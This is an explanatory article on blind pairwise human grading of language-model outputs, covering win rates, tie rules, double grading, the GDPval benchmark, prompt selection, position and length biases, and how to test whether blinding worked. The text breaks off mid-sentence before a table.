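# Blind pairwise human grading of language-model outputs: graders, double grading, adjudication and agreement with known answers

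## What blind pairwise grading is

Blind pairwise grading is a way to find out which of two language models, or two versions of one model, gives better answers. A person reads two responses to the same prompt without knowing which system wrote which, and records which is better. Researchers repeat this over many prompts, and each system's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The method is most useful for tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing a summary, a business letter or a set of slides.

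### From prompts to a win rate

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model writes better replies to customers than its old one. It collects 100 customer messages to serve as prompts and runs each through both models. Grading software shows each pair of responses side by side as A and B, in shuffled order and without the models' names. A person, called the grader, reads the message and both replies and records a label of "A better", "B better" or "tie".

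One person's label may reflect a slip or a personal preference. Careful evaluators therefore use double grading, in which a second grader labels the same pair independently, without seeing the first label. If the two labels match, that label is final, and if they differ, a third person, called an adjudicator, decides. Once every pair has a final label, the company matches A and B back to the models and counts the results.

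Suppose the new model wins 52 pairs, loses 38 and ties 10. Its win rate is 52% if only outright wins count, 57% if a tie counts as half a win, and 62% if a tie counts as a full win ("wins or ties"). The same labels give all three rates, so a win rate is hard to interpret unless its author states the rule for ties.

### Agreement and correctness

Grading is blind when the grader knows neither which system produced each response nor what other graders chose. Hiding which system wrote each response keeps the systems' reputations out of the judgment. If graders could see each other's choices, their agreement would be weak evidence, because one might have followed the other.

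Evaluators judge the labels on reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently repeated grading would give the same labels. Validity is how well the labels measure the quality the evaluator set out to measure. Labels can be completely reliable without being valid at all.

Suppose a prompt asks how much a borrower owes after two years on a $1,000 loan at 10% interest, compounded yearly. Response A explains the calculation in tidy steps and arrives at $1,200. Response B gives only the answer, $1,210, which is correct because the second year's interest is charged on $1,100. Three graders read the pair without doing the calculation, and all choose A for its clear explanation. They agree perfectly and would probably choose A again next week, but their labels are useless for measuring which response is correct. An adjudicator would never see the pair because the graders agree.

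The error shows up when the labels are compared with ground truth, which is a right answer for the pair, fixed independently of the graders under test. Here anyone with a calculator can supply that answer. Nobody can do so in the same sense for two letters of condolence, so evaluators of such writing rely heavily on agreement. This is reasonable up to a point. Graders who cannot reproduce their labels are measuring very little, so low reliability is evidence against validity. But high reliability alone shows only that the graders share a standard, which may be the wrong one.

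### Where the method came from

Measuring by comparison is much older than language models. In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which showed how to build a numerical scale using only choices between two things. Thurstone assumed that the impression an item makes varies from one judgment to the next along a bell curve. The more two items' curves overlap, the more evenly judges split between them, so the share who prefer one item gives the distance between the two. In the simplest version of the model, a 50–50 split means a distance of zero, and an 84–16 split means about one standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. Thurstone applied the method to opinions that have no physical unit, for instance by asking students which of two crimes was more serious.

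Language-model researchers began using human comparisons on a large scale around 2020. That year, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had people choose between summaries of the same text. They trained one model to predict these choices and used its predictions to train another to write better summaries. They also used human comparisons to judge the result. In 2022, OpenAI extended the approach to many kinds of instructions with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 2023, the website Chatbot Arena opened the grading to the public. Visitors typed a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and voted before learning the models' names.

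### GDPval, a full example

Those comparisons mostly took minutes. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to whole pieces of professional work in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of how well models do the jobs that people are paid for. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published results used these. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work that a human expert produced in response.

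*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a poster, shows one task in full. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a manual for booking the club's on-site lodgings, using one document with the steps and another with the screenshots. The manual must be a PDF, easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen. Graders could not use an answer key to decide which of two such manuals is better.

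OpenAI gave experts from the relevant occupation the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables and justify the ranking. The blinding was imperfect because a model's style could reveal its identity. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the human expert's work. Unlike the procedure above, this one compares a model with a human professional instead of another model, and the paper describes no adjudicator, only rates computed from the graders' verdicts.

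The design is slow and expensive. With 220 tasks, three attempts and three graders, each model requires 220 × 9 = 1,980 comparisons. An average comparison took over an hour, so grading one model takes at least about 2,000 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues also report that the first time an expert graded a particular task, it took 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take roughly 3,600 hours, or about a year and nine months of full-time work for one person, and cost roughly $170,000. The true number of hours is probably between these two estimates, because a grader who returns to a task has already read the files. The dollar figure is more likely too low, since people this experienced earn more than the median. By contrast, double grading the 100 customer replies at three minutes a pair would take ten hours.

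Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the human expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues' *GDPval* first described this as "just over half the tasks", which a later version corrected to "just under half". OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the professionals outright 39.0% of the time, and the older GPT-4o did so 12.5% of the time. In their written justifications, graders most often said they preferred the human's work because the model, whichever it was, had not fully followed the instructions. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance.

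A win rate can also be used to estimate how much time a model saves, and in GDPval the estimate depends heavily on it. Someone has to review the model's work and redo it when it falls short. If w is the win rate, the expected time per task is therefore the model's time, plus the review time, plus (1 − w) times the professional's time. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 alone was about 90 times faster, but its expected time with review and rework is about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a speedup of 1.12 times. With GPT-4o the factor is 0.87, so the professional would have been quicker working alone.

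Scores have climbed steeply since. The top model had already reached roughly 74% wins and ties in the 2026 poster. The most recent figures appear to date from April 2026, when OpenAI listed 84.9% for its new GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures count ties as wins, a choice that matters enough that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts outright wins by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative.

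The best models match or beat the human baseline five times in six, so it no longer separates them well. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the human's work with work from stronger and stronger models. Reporting has since moved toward comparing models with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* rates models on GDPval tasks using Elo, a chess rating system that ranks competitors by their wins and losses against each other. It fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores from an earlier version of this ranking, with 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,759.6 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but no wins-or-ties figure. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 52% of the time. It doesn't show how either model would compare with a professional. OpenAI's September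 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval row in its table of professional-work benchmarks.

### Why people still do the grading

Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts as graders, even though each expert comparison costs $86 and OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with the experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another. Some of their reasons are practical and will soon be out of date. The automated grader could not access the internet, lacked certain fonts and handled sounds other than speech poorly, so they marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable.

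A more lasting problem is bias. The automated grader ran on GPT-5, and it agreed less with the experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. A grader that may favour one of the models being compared is a poor choice, however cheap it is. OpenAI needed human labels to detect this possible bias, and the comparison with human labels must be repeated for every new grader or new generation of models.

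There are also questions where human judgment is what is being measured, such as whether people find an interactive scene pleasant to explore. In November 2026, human graders still supplied the ratings for AA-3D, a benchmark of how well models build interactive 3D experiences, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) notes.

The method is a poor fit for other questions, whoever does the grading. If software can check an answer, as it can with the loan calculation or a program that must pass a set of tests, it makes more sense to run the check than to collect a preference, which adds cost and a chance of error.

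Pairwise labels also only rank two responses against each other, and don't show whether either is good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, so a high win rate would not have meant that a model was ready to hire there. The tasks and models differ from those behind the 84.9%, so the two results do not conflict.

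A win rate hides the size of a defeat as well. OpenAI had further experts look at a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings called it bad or catastrophic, with roughly 3% in the catastrophic class, which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the win rate, a report that lacks some helpful detail and a dangerous medical error each count as one loss. Anyone worried about rare disasters should count the disasters. (Another 23% of the ratings reversed the original verdict and preferred the model's work, a fair warning about relying on one grader.)

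Finally, a grader who compares finished responses cannot see how a model behaves over the course of a job. GDPval's requests contain all the context a professional would need, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people, so its win rates cannot be applied to jobs that consist mostly of such work.

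## Choosing the pairs, the question and the answer options

A win rate applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure it, so the evaluator must first decide where to get the prompts. If the systems already have users, a random sample of real requests is the natural choice. The company comparing customer replies would draw 100 messages at random from recent mail, including routine ones. It may want extra complaints, because a bad reply to a complaint does more harm, but then it has to weight the results by each type's share of the mail. Suppose complaints are 10% of the mail and half of the sample, and the new model wins 70% of the complaints and 50% of everything else. The raw win rate is 60%, but the rate for the actual mix of mail is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 50%, or 52%.

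Where no such record exists, someone has to write the prompts, and the choice of writer can greatly affect the result. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, trained a small Arabic–English model to answer in keeping with Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Three senior scholars wrote 50 test prompts each, and all three graded every pair. The model trained on expert-approved example answers beat the baseline in 51.3% of the labels and lost in 14.4%. It won 80.0% on one scholar's prompts but 33.3% and 40.7% on the other two sets, with the same models and graders throughout.

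Choosing test prompts because a model failed on them also biases the test against that model. For their training data, Sencar and colleagues kept only prompts on which at least one model gave an unacceptable answer, which makes sense for teaching a model. To avoid biasing the test, they had the 150 test prompts written afterwards, without probing for failures.

A fixed, curated set of prompts gives steadier results than prompts users write themselves. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found 1.5 times less variance between prompts on MT-Bench, a curated set, than on Chatbot Arena. Lee recommends curated prompts for ranking models on a small budget and open-ended ones for learning how models will do in real use. Lee also argues that curated prompts widen the gap between models, but this is less convincing because the median gap between the win rate and 50%, excluding ties,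 was smaller on MT-Bench (28.5 points) than on Chatbot Arena (32.1).

### The same conditions for both systems

Both systems should get the same prompt, word for word, with the same files, tools and time limit. If only one can search the web, the labels measure the effect of search as well as the model, which can be a fair way to compare two products but not two models.

The number of attempts each answer is picked from also matters. In an experiment at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, described in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had four models answer a question about listening tests 20 times each, then picked each model's best and worst answer for grading. In the pairwise comparisons, Luminous Base produced the top text on most criteria, although it had the lowest leaderboard score of the four. GPT-4 still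 came first overall because its worst answer was not much weaker than its best. An evaluator who shows graders only the best of 20 attempts could therefore rank Luminous Base first, while one who shows typical attempts would more likely rank GPT-4 first.

It is safest to fix the number of attempts in advance and grade either the first one or all of them, as OpenAI did with three attempts per task in GDPval. The evaluator should also record the model version and the date. Popp and colleagues generated their texts over two months and note that the models may have changed during that time.

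### Leaving out pairs that look alike

Some evaluators drop pairs of nearly identical responses because grading them seems a waste of money, but this changes what the result means. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs are nearly identical and the new model wins 36 of the other 60. Its win rate is 60% on the pairs that visibly differ, but 56% over all 100 if each of the 40 counts as a tie worth half a win. The second figure better describes what a customer picked at random would experience.

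Dropping close pairs also raises the measured agreement between graders. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, paid 420 online workers to compare 1,352 pairs of answers that people and GPT-4o had written from search results. Five workers labelled each pair on seven questions. On 290 pairs they reached no majority for most of the questions. Without those pairs, average agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that gain is circular, since the removed pairs were the ones the workers had disagreed on. But many of those pairs do seem to have been close, because three experts who labelled 30 of them reached an agreement of only 0.03.

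Evaluators who filter pairs should do so before grading starts, using a rule that does not depend on the labels, and report how many pairs they removed. The rule could use scores from an automated judge. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, the automated judge's preference matched the human preference about half the time when its scores for the two outputs were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten points apart.

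Filtering is less of a problem in training data, where there is no win rate to distort. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, wanted clear examples to train a model on. They had a model judge each pair of reasoning traces eight times and kept the 85% of pairs on which at least five verdicts matched.

### One question or several

"Which response is better?" is the simplest question to ask, but it leaves each grader to decide how to weigh accuracy against clarity or brevity. Gienapp and colleagues asked it last, after six narrower questions such as which response "is easier to follow?" and which "looks at more aspects of the topic?" The overall verdict correlated most strongly with which response better answered the query (rank correlation 0.52). Ease of following and breadth were only weakly correlated with each other (0.18), which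 a single overall label would not have shown.

Graders may not spend the extra time that more questions take, though. The workers took 25 minutes on average for 15 pairs, or 100 seconds a pair. At the fast reading speed that Gienapp and colleagues assume, reading two 250-word responses takes about 83 seconds. That leaves 17 seconds to answer seven questions, so many workers presumably skimmed.

Separate criteria are most useful when different systems lead on different ones. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, compared mathematical proofs by language models on 382 competition problems. They used five dimensions:

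- conciseness
- how far the proof avoids heavy calculation
- how easy the argument is to follow
- how varied a model's proofs of the same problem are
- how well the model follows a requested method

Software and AI models did the judging, so the results don't show how people would grade, but the design works equally well with people. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise and least calculation-heavy proofs, while GPT-5.6 Sol was best at following a requested method. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last on conciseness, with solutions 3.5 times as wordy as necessary. Which model is best overall depends on how much the reader values each of these qualities. Petrov and colleagues point out that an expert can supply missing steps that a novice needs to see.

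Some criteria are easier to measure than to ask graders about. For conciseness, Petrov and colleagues had a strong model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then divided the original length by the shortened length. The proof with the lower score wins, unless the gap is 10% or less of the larger score, which counts as a tie. For example, a 600-word proof that shrinks to 300 words scores 2.0, and a 400-word proof that shrinks to 250 scores 1.6. The gap is 20%, so the second proof wins. Graders can't judge variety from a single pair, because they need to see several attempts at the same problem.

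One evaluation compared two proofs only when both were correct, because otherwise weak models would have scored well with elegant-looking proofs that were wrong. Human evaluations can do the same by checking correctness first and comparing style only among correct responses. The drawback is that a weak model is then compared only on problems it can solve, so its style results should be reported with its share of correct answers.

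### Putting correctness above style

If graders give one overall label, the written instructions have to rank the criteria. Sencar and colleagues listed six in rough order of priority: factual correctness, consistency with the target tradition, faithfulness to the prompt, completeness, quality of reasoning and overall usefulness. Their guidelines add that "minor stylistic differences should generally not determine the outcome" and treat invented citations and statistics as especially severe errors. The guidelines in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026) are stricter, with "correctness" as "the primary consideration" and length, fluency, politeness and formatting counting only when the responses are otherwise tied.

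Such a ranking is easy to apply when graders can check correctness. Sun and colleagues showed graders the reference answer, and their labels matched an automatic scorer's at least 97% of the time on questions about a single response from each system. The three scholars had no answer key, and their agreement was only 0.14 on Fleiss' kappa, another scale on which 0 means chance agreement. Longer answers also tended to win, and the winning model's answers averaged 340 words against the baseline's 152. Completeness was one of the criteria, so some of this may be because graders followed the instructions, but Sencar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate that effect from a simple preference for length.

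The wording of the criteria also needs testing. Popp and colleagues asked people to judge "honesty", which they defined through correctness, relevance, completeness and keeping to the source text. In interviews, nine of the 20 participants said they had trouble deciding whether a text was honest. Some thought they would need to know the author's intent. Participants also struggled to tell "readability" from "fluency". Trying the questions on a few people first would catch most of these problems. "Does the reply state anything false?" is easier to answer than "Is the reply honest?"

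### What each answer option does to the data

If graders can choose only A or B, they have to guess on pairs that are too close to call, and each guess counts as a win for one side. Two graders guessing independently on 40 such pairs will disagree on about 20, and their guesses pull the win rate toward 50%.

A tie option removes the guessing, but graders vary widely in how often they use it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where experts judged aesthetic quality, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who chose more ties agreed less with the consensus. They may have been avoiding hard choices, or the others may have been guessing. Gienapp and colleagues' results give some support to the second explanation, since experts chose the neutral option more often than crowd workers did on the closest pairs. A precise definition of a tie helps. In *Debiasing as a Measurement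 Intervention* (2026), graders had explicit checks for whether two answers to a financial question were equivalent, and two blind graders agreed on the preference in 49 of 50 pairs.

The share of ties also depends on the material. It is 14.7% in *BayesJudge* (2026), but those ties come from converting separate ratings of summaries into pairs, so no grader chose "tie". In *ReFigBench*, 30% of the human labels had no winner. In Sun and colleagues' human check of 1,500 pairs, 36.5% of the labels were ties. When graders put correctness first and both answers are right, they may have little else on which to base a choice.

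At that rate, less than two-thirds of the labels distinguish the systems. Dropping the ties makes the winner look stronger. Sencar and colleagues' example-trained model won 51.3% of all labels, but 78% once ties were dropped. Lee also drops ties, describes the result as a best case, and finds that ties cluster where two models are close. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of ties, however they treat them.

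A "both bad" option separates ties between good answers from ties between bad ones, which mean very different things to a customer. In the same comparison, 19.8% of labels were ties between good answers and 14.4% were "Both Fail". The model's rate of wins or ties is 71% if only ties between good answers count and 85.5% if both kinds do. But with this option, graders must also judge whether the responses are good enough, and they set that standard in different places. One scholar chose "Both Fail" for 32.0% of the pairs, and the other two for 6.0% and 5.3%. The option also leaves graders unsure what to choose when both responses are bad but one is clearly worse. It is cleaner to ask for the comparison first and then, separately, whether each response is good enough to use.

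"Cannot judge" should also be a separate option. Sun and colleagues combined it with "both bad", and the joint label took 8.3% of the total, so readers cannot tell how often the responses failed and how often the grader could not judge them. Failed responses are a result about the systems, while an inability to judge calls for a different grader or a repaired file.

A strength scale shows how serious a disagreement is. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people label each of 720 pairs. Of the labels, 44% were "a little better", 36% were "much better" and 20% were no preference. The two people chose opposite winners on 19% of the pairs, and on another 22% only one of them had a preference. On 13% they were at least three steps apart on the five-step scale, meaning one called a response much better and the other preferred the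 other response. However, finer labels are noisier, and graders repeat "slightly better" less reliably than "much better".

### Does the format change the result?

A simpler alternative to pairwise comparison is to have graders rate each response on its own. Popp and colleagues tested four ways of collecting labels on the same eight texts, with five people per method, and added spoken and written feedback. GPT-4 came first in all four. Luminous Base came second in pairwise comparison and Llama 2 came second in the other three, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

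| Method | Average time | Estimated cost of comparing four models |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 61 minutes | €3,673 |
| Picking the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | €2,179 |
| Yes-or-no questions about each text | 33 minutes | €2,492 |
| Five-point rating of each text | 26 minutes | €169 |

Pairwise comparison took more time than rating in this study because the design required many more answers. Comparing eight texts with one another takes 28 pairs, or 280 answers on ten criteria, while rating them takes 80. The pairwise graders were faster per answer, at about 13 seconds against 20, though three of the five found the work tedious. An evaluation of two systems needs only one comparison per prompt where rating needs two scores, so most of the difference in work should disappear. The estimates of how much work each method needs also rest on effect sizes from only five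 people per method, which is very little data.

Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a larger test with 33 graders, all from a graduate computer science course. The graders compared the two responses in each pair directly and also rated each response from 1 to 5, at a different time and in a different order. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The difference between the two ratings gave an implied preference. Two graders had the same preference on 59% of pairs when they compared directly and on 54% when they rated. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.40 for direct comparison and 0.38 for ratings, so neither format was clearly better.

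A more worrying result is that the same person's preference matched across the two formats on only 60% of pairs, about as often as two different people agreed within one format. Some of this inconsistency would also appear if people repeated the same format. But most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other, which suggests that the format affects which pairs are hard.

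Other studies favour pairs. After removing the least reliable workers, Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement of 0.41 for pairwise labels, against 0.21 for ratings with a similar correction. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the experts' rankings were also closer to the consensus when they compared pairs. A likely reason is that some experts rated more harshly than others. One expert's average score was 2.30 out of 5, while another's was 3.65. These differences cancel out when the same person judges both responses. They also cancel out when one of a person's two ratings is subtracted from the other, which may be why Dsouza and Kovatchev found such a small gap.

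For deciding which of two systems is better, then, pairwise comparison is at least as good a choice as rating.

### A model instruction sheet

For the customer replies, the instructions could fit on one page:

1. Read the customer's message and then both replies in full. Software shuffles A and B for every pair, so the letters tell you nothing.
2. Check the facts first. A reply with a wrong price, an invented policy or a promise the company cannot keep loses to a reply without one, however well it reads.
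3. If both replies are correct, prefer the one that answers what the customer asked. If both do, prefer the one that leaves out nothing the customer needs, and after that the clearer one.
4. Do not reward length, formatting or a style that happens to be yours.
5. Choose "A better", "B better" or "tie". Choose "tie" only if you would not mind which reply the customer received. If you name a winner, mark it "slightly" or "much" better.
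6. For each reply, answer separately: could the company send this as it stands? Two replies that both fail can still have a winner.
7. Choose "cannot judge" if text is missing or you lack the knowledge to check a claim that matters, and write down which.

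## Hiding which system wrote which response

A grader can learn where a response came from in many ways besides seeing the model's name. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, gave six models the same story briefs, either all at once or one requirement at a time, and showed people the two resulting stories side by side. They hid the model's name, the way it had received the brief, the scores from automated judges, any record of the text's origin and the other graders' judgments, and they put the two stories in random order.

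An evaluator comparing customer replies needs a similar list of things to hide:

- the systems' names, including in file names, document properties and web addresses
- differences in packaging, such as a PDF from one system and plain text from the other, or one reply appearing on screen faster
- automatic scores, which would pull graders toward them and spoil any later comparison between human and automated judgments
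- other graders' labels and comments
- the hypothesis, meaning which system the evaluator expects or hopes will win

Software should randomly assign the two systems to the letters A and B, separately for every pair and every grader. If the new model were always A, a grader who recognised it in one pair could identify it in all the others, and any habit of favouring the left side of the screen would count as a preference for the new model. The software should record which letter stood for which system in a separate file, the key, which neither the graders nor the adjudicator can open. The evaluator joins the key to the labels only after all labels are final.

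### What the order of A and B does

Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of replies and have no tie option. In 80 pairs one reply is clearly better, and the new model wins 50 of these. In the other 20 the replies are equally good, and graders pick whichever is on the left. The new model then wins 70% of all pairs if it is always on the left, and 50% if it is always on the right. If the order is balanced, it wins about half of those 20 and about 60% overall, which matches the result of counting the 20 as ties worth half a win each.

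The habit still lowers agreement when the software shuffles the order separately for each grader. Two graders who share the habit and see every pair in the same order agree on all 100 pairs, but on the 20 close pairs they agree only because of the order. With separate shuffling, they see the same order on only about 10 of those 20, so agreement falls to about 90%, a figure less inflated by the shared habit.

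An evaluator can go further and always give the two graders opposite orders, using a coin toss to decide who gets which. Agreement then drops to 80%, and all 20 close pairs go to the adjudicator. This adds ten adjudications, but no label becomes final just because both graders favoured the same side of the screen.

Balancing the order also cannot recover a preference hidden by a grader's habit of choosing by position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) notes that an AI judge that always picks the first text gives a 50% win rate in any comparison, however good one side is. Across 27 runs with AI judges, the order decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. At that median, if a judge prefers one system on 70% of the remaining items, that system's measured win rate is only 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%, or 62%.

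People seem to be much less sensitive to order, at least on average. The largest measurement comes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that named a winner. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of them, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point. They add that the even split is consistent with how the data release was balanced, so it may be weaker evidence about voters' habits than the small margin of error suggests.

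A second data set shows the same pattern. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while the AI judge Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60% of the time. But the twelve AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, more often favored the first position. When the same two responses were shown in both orders, the judges chose whichever came first both times on 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times on 4.2%.

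The position of options can affect human choices too. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), people picked the astronomical images that most resembled a reference image, and they favoured images placed closer to the reference on the page. The effect was statistically significant but changed the final results very little, partly because the placement was random. People chose from several images at once, so the size of the effect may differ for pairs.

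An average near 50% can also hide graders who lean in opposite directions, so checking each grader separately is useful. *AgentLens* (2026), which has AI judges compare coding agents, separates the real difference from the order effect by scoring each pair in both orders. The same method works for win rates. In the example above, the new model wins 70% of the pairs when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. The average, 60%, is its win rate with order balanced out, and half the difference, 10 points, is how much being on the left adds to that rate.

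With only 50 pairs in each position, however, chance could easily produce a 19-point gap between the two rates, so even this strong habit would be hard to detect. A small evaluation should therefore balance the order rather than try to detect a bias and correct for it. With a lot of data, statistical models that rank systems from pairwise results can include a term for order, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to 1977.

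Counting how often a grader picks the left response can mislead if the better responses are mostly on one side. This happened in *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion. The correct answer was in the second position in most of the items its human annotators saw, so annotators who answered correctly looked as if they favoured that position.

### What still gives a system away

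Shuffled letter labels and clean file names do not hide a model's writing style. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names but left style and content unchanged so that graders would judge the work as the model had produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

There are good reasons for that choice. Customers see the em dashes in a reply, and an irritating tone is part of the product. Rewriting can also damage the content. *PeerReveal* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-written peer reviews, checked 1,810 AI rewrites of human reviews against the originals. An AI judge rated 91.2% of them faithful. Most of the others lost a detail such as a citation or a small correction, but the reviewer's overall verdict survived in 99.5% of cases.

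A rewrite that loses a detail is a problem for an evaluation, even if it would be good for most readers, because that detail may be what separates two good responses. If an evaluator restyled both responses and each had an 8.8% chance of losing something, about one pair in six would contain a damaged response. The damage might also be uneven, since a rewriting model may handle text like its own more faithfully.

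The argument against leaving style unchanged is that the labels may then measure a system's reputation. A grader who has read that Claude is the best writer may overlook a clumsy paragraph in response B if they think it sounds like Claude. Graders will probably also choose a tie less often when they think they know which system wrote a response. Double grading won't catch this bias when both graders share the same opinion of a system.

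A reasonable compromise is to remove details that identify a system but leave its writing style unchanged. The evaluator can put both responses in the same file format and font, and replace a model's own name with a neutral word. If a model introduces itself as Grok in a customer reply that it should write on the company's behalf, that is a real fault, so the evaluator should count such cases separately before hiding the name. The evaluator can leave em dashes in and test whether they matter.

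### Testing whether the blinding worked

The usual test of blinding is to show graders some of the pairs again after they have finished all their labels and ask them to guess which system wrote each response. Asking earlier would prompt them to look for clues in the remaining pairs. The evaluator then compares the accuracy of the guesses with chance, which is 50% for two systems, and checks whether the win rate depends on what graders guessed.

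Suppose graders guess the source of 100 pairs, none of them tied, of which the new model won 60.

| Guess about the source | Pairs | Won by the new model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 45 | 69% |
| Wrong | 35 | 15 | 43% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Guessing would give between 40 and 60 right answers about 95% of the time, so 65 means that something revealed which system wrote which reply. The new model also did far better when graders recognised it than when they mistook its reply for the old model's.

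The 43% is also biased, because on those 35 pairs graders who favour the new model would have favoured the old model's response, mistaking it for the new one's. If the belief shifts the win rate by the same number of points in either direction, and the two groups of pairs are otherwise alike, the calculation is the same as for order. Half the sum of 69% and 43% is 56%, the win rate without the belief, and half the difference is 13 points, the effect of the belief. Graders were right 30 percentage points more often than they were wrong, so the leak added 0.3 × 13, or about 4 points, raising the win rate from 56% to 60%.

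The same table could come from unbiased graders. People expect a new model to be better, so some graders will have picked the better reply first and then guessed that the new model wrote it. A grader who always reasons this way guesses right on every pair the new model won and wrong on every pair it lost. The new model's win rate is then 100% among the correct guesses and 0% among the wrong ones, but the original 60% is still sound. Under these two explanations, the true figure in the example is between 56% and 60%.

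To find out whether graders recognised a system or guessed from their preference, the evaluator can ask what prompted each guess. "It uses a lot of dashes" suggests recognition, whereas "it was better" suggests that the preference came first. The evaluator can also ask people who don't grade the pairs to study named samples of each system and then guess the sources. Their guesses can't follow from the graders' preferences, although a well-written reply may still be easier to attribute. If the new model wins equally often on the pairs these people recognise and the pairs they don't, recognition probably had little effect on the grades.

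### What knowing the source does to a judgment

Guessing tests show whether graders know the source, but measuring how much that knowledge affects their ratings requires showing people the same text with and without its origin. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline did this with advertising and campaign texts by professional writers and by GPT-4. Readers who did not know the source rated the AI's texts higher. Naming the sources narrowed the gap but did not reverse it. Almost all of the change came from readers rating the human texts higher when they knew a person had written them, while the AI label made little difference.

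If professional graders react the same way, leaks in a comparison like GDPval would tend to help the human expert and make the models' win rates slightly too low. That is a guess, because those readers judged short persuasive texts in 2023, and experts grading spreadsheets may react differently. In a comparison of two models, neither is favored for being human, and the effect of a leak depends on what graders think of the two companies.

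An evaluator can measure the effect on their own graders by telling a random half of them that AI may have written some of the texts. Peer Review Congress' *Organizers and Advisory Board* describes an experiment that did this with people who wrote or assessed reviews of scientific manuscripts. Half of the reviewers were told that their reviews might be AI-augmented, whether or not this was true, so any difference in scores between the two halves would come from the information, not the reviews. The design was less clean for the people assessing the reviews, because the informed half also had to try to identify the AI-written ones. Looking for AI may change how someone reads as much as knowing about it does.

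### Blind graders can still be swayed by presentation

Blinding does not stop graders from preferring a response for its neat headings or its length, because these features can influence their judgment even when they don't know which model wrote the response. In the comparisons in *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer response 60.2% of the time and AI judges chose it 64.9% of the time. Some of this may reflect a preference for completeness rather than for length itself.

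Visitors to Compar:IA learn the models' names only after voting, and the votes cover 116 models. Zilinskas and colleagues measured each answer's formatting, length and language at the time of the vote. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of winning depends on which two models wrote the answers and on how the answers differ in presentation. Including the models' identities adjusts for the fact that some models both format heavily and win often.

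Bold text and varied vocabulary had the steadiest links with winning. They measured variety as the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on an answer's total length. With all features in the model, a difference of one standard deviation went with these changes in the odds of winning:

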